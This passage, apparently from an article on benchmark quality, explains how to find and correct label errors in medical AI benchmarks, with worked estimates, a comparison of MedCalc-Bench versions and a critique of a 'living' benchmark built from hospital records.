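Medical device regulators face the same problem with diagnostic tests. The FDA, the American regulator, gives an example in its guidance in which 220 people take both a new test and an older, imperfect one. The two tests agree on 211 people. A definitive test of the other nine then shows that the new test was right about eight of them.

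| Measure | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original agreement between the two tests | 211 of 220 | 95.9% |
| Agreement after rechecking the nine disagreements | 219 of 220 | 99.5% |
| True accuracy of the new test | 212 of 220 | 96.4% |

The second figure is too high because both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would improve the apparent agreement. Its remedy is to also give the definitive test to some of the people on whom the tests agreed. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* likewise gives "discrepant testing" as an example of a practice that introduces bias.

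A random sample of a benchmark's labels lets us estimate how many label errors the systems missed. Suppose the benchmark has 2,000 labels, and strong systems agree on a different answer for 200 of them.

| Group | Labels | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems agree against the label | 200 | 200 | 90 | 90 |
| All others | 1,800 | 150 | 3 | 36 |
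| Total | 2,000 | 350 | 93 | 126 (6.3%) |

A system that gave the agreed answer to the 200 questions and matched the label on the other 1,800 scores 90% against the original labels. If the agreed answer is right on all 90 of the questions with wrong labels, correcting those labels raises the score to 94.5%. But the system also matched about 36 wrong labels among the 1,800, so its true accuracy is nearer 92.7%. The team can publish this estimate even though it has found only three of the 36.

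The estimate is rough. With three errors in 150 labels, the larger group could plausibly contain 7 to 103 wrong labels. A bigger sample would narrow the range, and is especially worth paying for when the systems' scores are high, because undetected label errors then account for a larger share of the systems' apparent mistakes.

### From one error to every affected report

The adjudicator should record why each label was wrong, because the cause determines how many other labels need checking. If a urologist misread one number, correcting one label is enough, but if a line in a blood-results table was wrong, every question the program generated from that line needs correcting.

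An error in a context can affect every report with its tag. The database makes these reports easy to find, and counting disagreements by tag can show where to look first. If strong systems agree on an answer that differs from the label for 5% of all labels, a tag with 40 labels would normally have about two such disagreements. If it has 12, a specialist should read that context before reviewing the reports one by one.

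Searching by tag can miss reports that need a new label. Suppose the team raises the haemoglobin threshold for diagnosing anaemia in men from 120 to 130 g/L. A report of a man with a haemoglobin of 125 now needs a label, but nobody tagged it because his result used to count as normal. The team therefore has to search the recorded haemoglobin values as well. If the context's title changes, the team also needs to regenerate the multiple-choice options and check whether the new title makes one of the wrong options correct.

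Ye and colleagues did something similar without tags. When the physicians' answers showed that Gemini had consistently applied a scoring rule differently, the team also revised the unreviewed items that used the same rule.

### Version numbers and changing guidelines

Correcting a benchmark changes the test, so a score means little without the version number. The creators of MedCalc-Bench began publishing revised versions in November 2025. In January 2026, Anthropic published scores for its Claude models without naming the version it had used. To find out which it was, Ye and colleagues ran two of the models on both the original release and version 1.2.

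| Model | Anthropic's figure | Version 1.0 | Version 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4% | 62.6% | 80.5% |

Anthropic's figures are closer to the results for version 1.0, so it probably used the original labels. The difference between the versions is larger than many differences between models, but it doesn't show how much the corrections helped. Version 1.2 also replaced about 70% of the test items and their annotations, and the new items could be easier.

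A project can avoid this confusion by correcting labels in one release and replacing questions in another. Each release should list every change with the old label, the new label, the reason and the date. The team should keep the old version available so that others can reproduce earlier scores, and rerun a few older systems on the new version to show how much their scores change.

Labels that were correct when written can also become outdated. One MedCalc-Bench calculation converts a daily dose of an opioid into the equivalent dose of morphine. For methadone doses above 60 mg a day, older American guidance used a conversion factor of 12, while the current guideline uses 4.7 and warns that the conversion is unreliable at high doses. A patient on 80 mg a day has a morphine equivalent of 960 mg under the old rule and 376 mg under the current one. Some American states still publish the older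 factors, so a system could reasonably give either answer.

If a question names the guideline's edition, as with cancer staging, its label stays correct when a new edition comes out, and the team can add a new question for that edition. If the question asks for current advice, the team must recheck its label whenever the guideline changes.

### A benchmark that renews itself

Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then memorize the answers. Correcting labels doesn't prevent this. Cahoon and colleagues try to address it in their "living" benchmark of hospital records by validating the process that writes the questions, so that they can rerun it on new patients.

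A language model first extracts dated facts from a patient's earlier notes. It then reads the note written on admission to hospital, to see what a doctor would want to know, and writes questions that the earlier facts can answer. Fifteen physicians judged 675 of these items against 14 criteria. These are some of the results:

| Criterion | Items that met it |
| --- | --- |
| The question is clinically relevant | 83.7% |
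| The question sounds natural | 73.3% |
| The answer is consistent with the record | 92.0% |
| The answer is complete | 89.8% |
| The answer contains only relevant information | 94.2% |
| The listed facts support the answer | 88.0% |

After this review, 508 of the 675 items (75%) remained. Cahoon and colleagues then generated 1,000 new questions about 100 patients admitted in 2026, without clinician review. They ran one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, on the new and old sets and measured recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that the model also gave. Average recall was 0.73 on the 508 remaining items, 0.73 on all 675 items and 0.70 on the new set.

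Cahoon and colleagues take this as evidence that the process can produce new benchmarks without further review. The results suggest that the new questions are about as hard as the old ones, at least for one model at one hospital system, but they don't show that the new labels are as trustworthy. The review removed a quarter of the original items without changing the average score, so the score is evidently a poor way to detect bad items. If the process produces bad items at the same rate as before, about 250 of the 1,000 new questions would fail the same review.

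A good reference answer may be only one of several acceptable answers. Cahoon and colleagues generated alternative interpretations of 100 of the original questions, and physicians accepted at least one alternative for 87 of them. When scoring used the accepted answer that best matched each system's output, average recall rose by 0.12. Some increase is inevitable when a system gets several chances to match, but the ranking also changed, and one configuration of Kimi K2.6 moved from tenth place to fourth.

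A living benchmark therefore still needs clinicians, though fewer. If they checked a random 100 questions from each new set of 1,000, they could estimate the share of unsuitable items to within about nine percentage points. Cahoon and colleagues validated the process only on records from Stanford, so a hospital with different patients or ways of writing notes should run this check before it relies on its first set.
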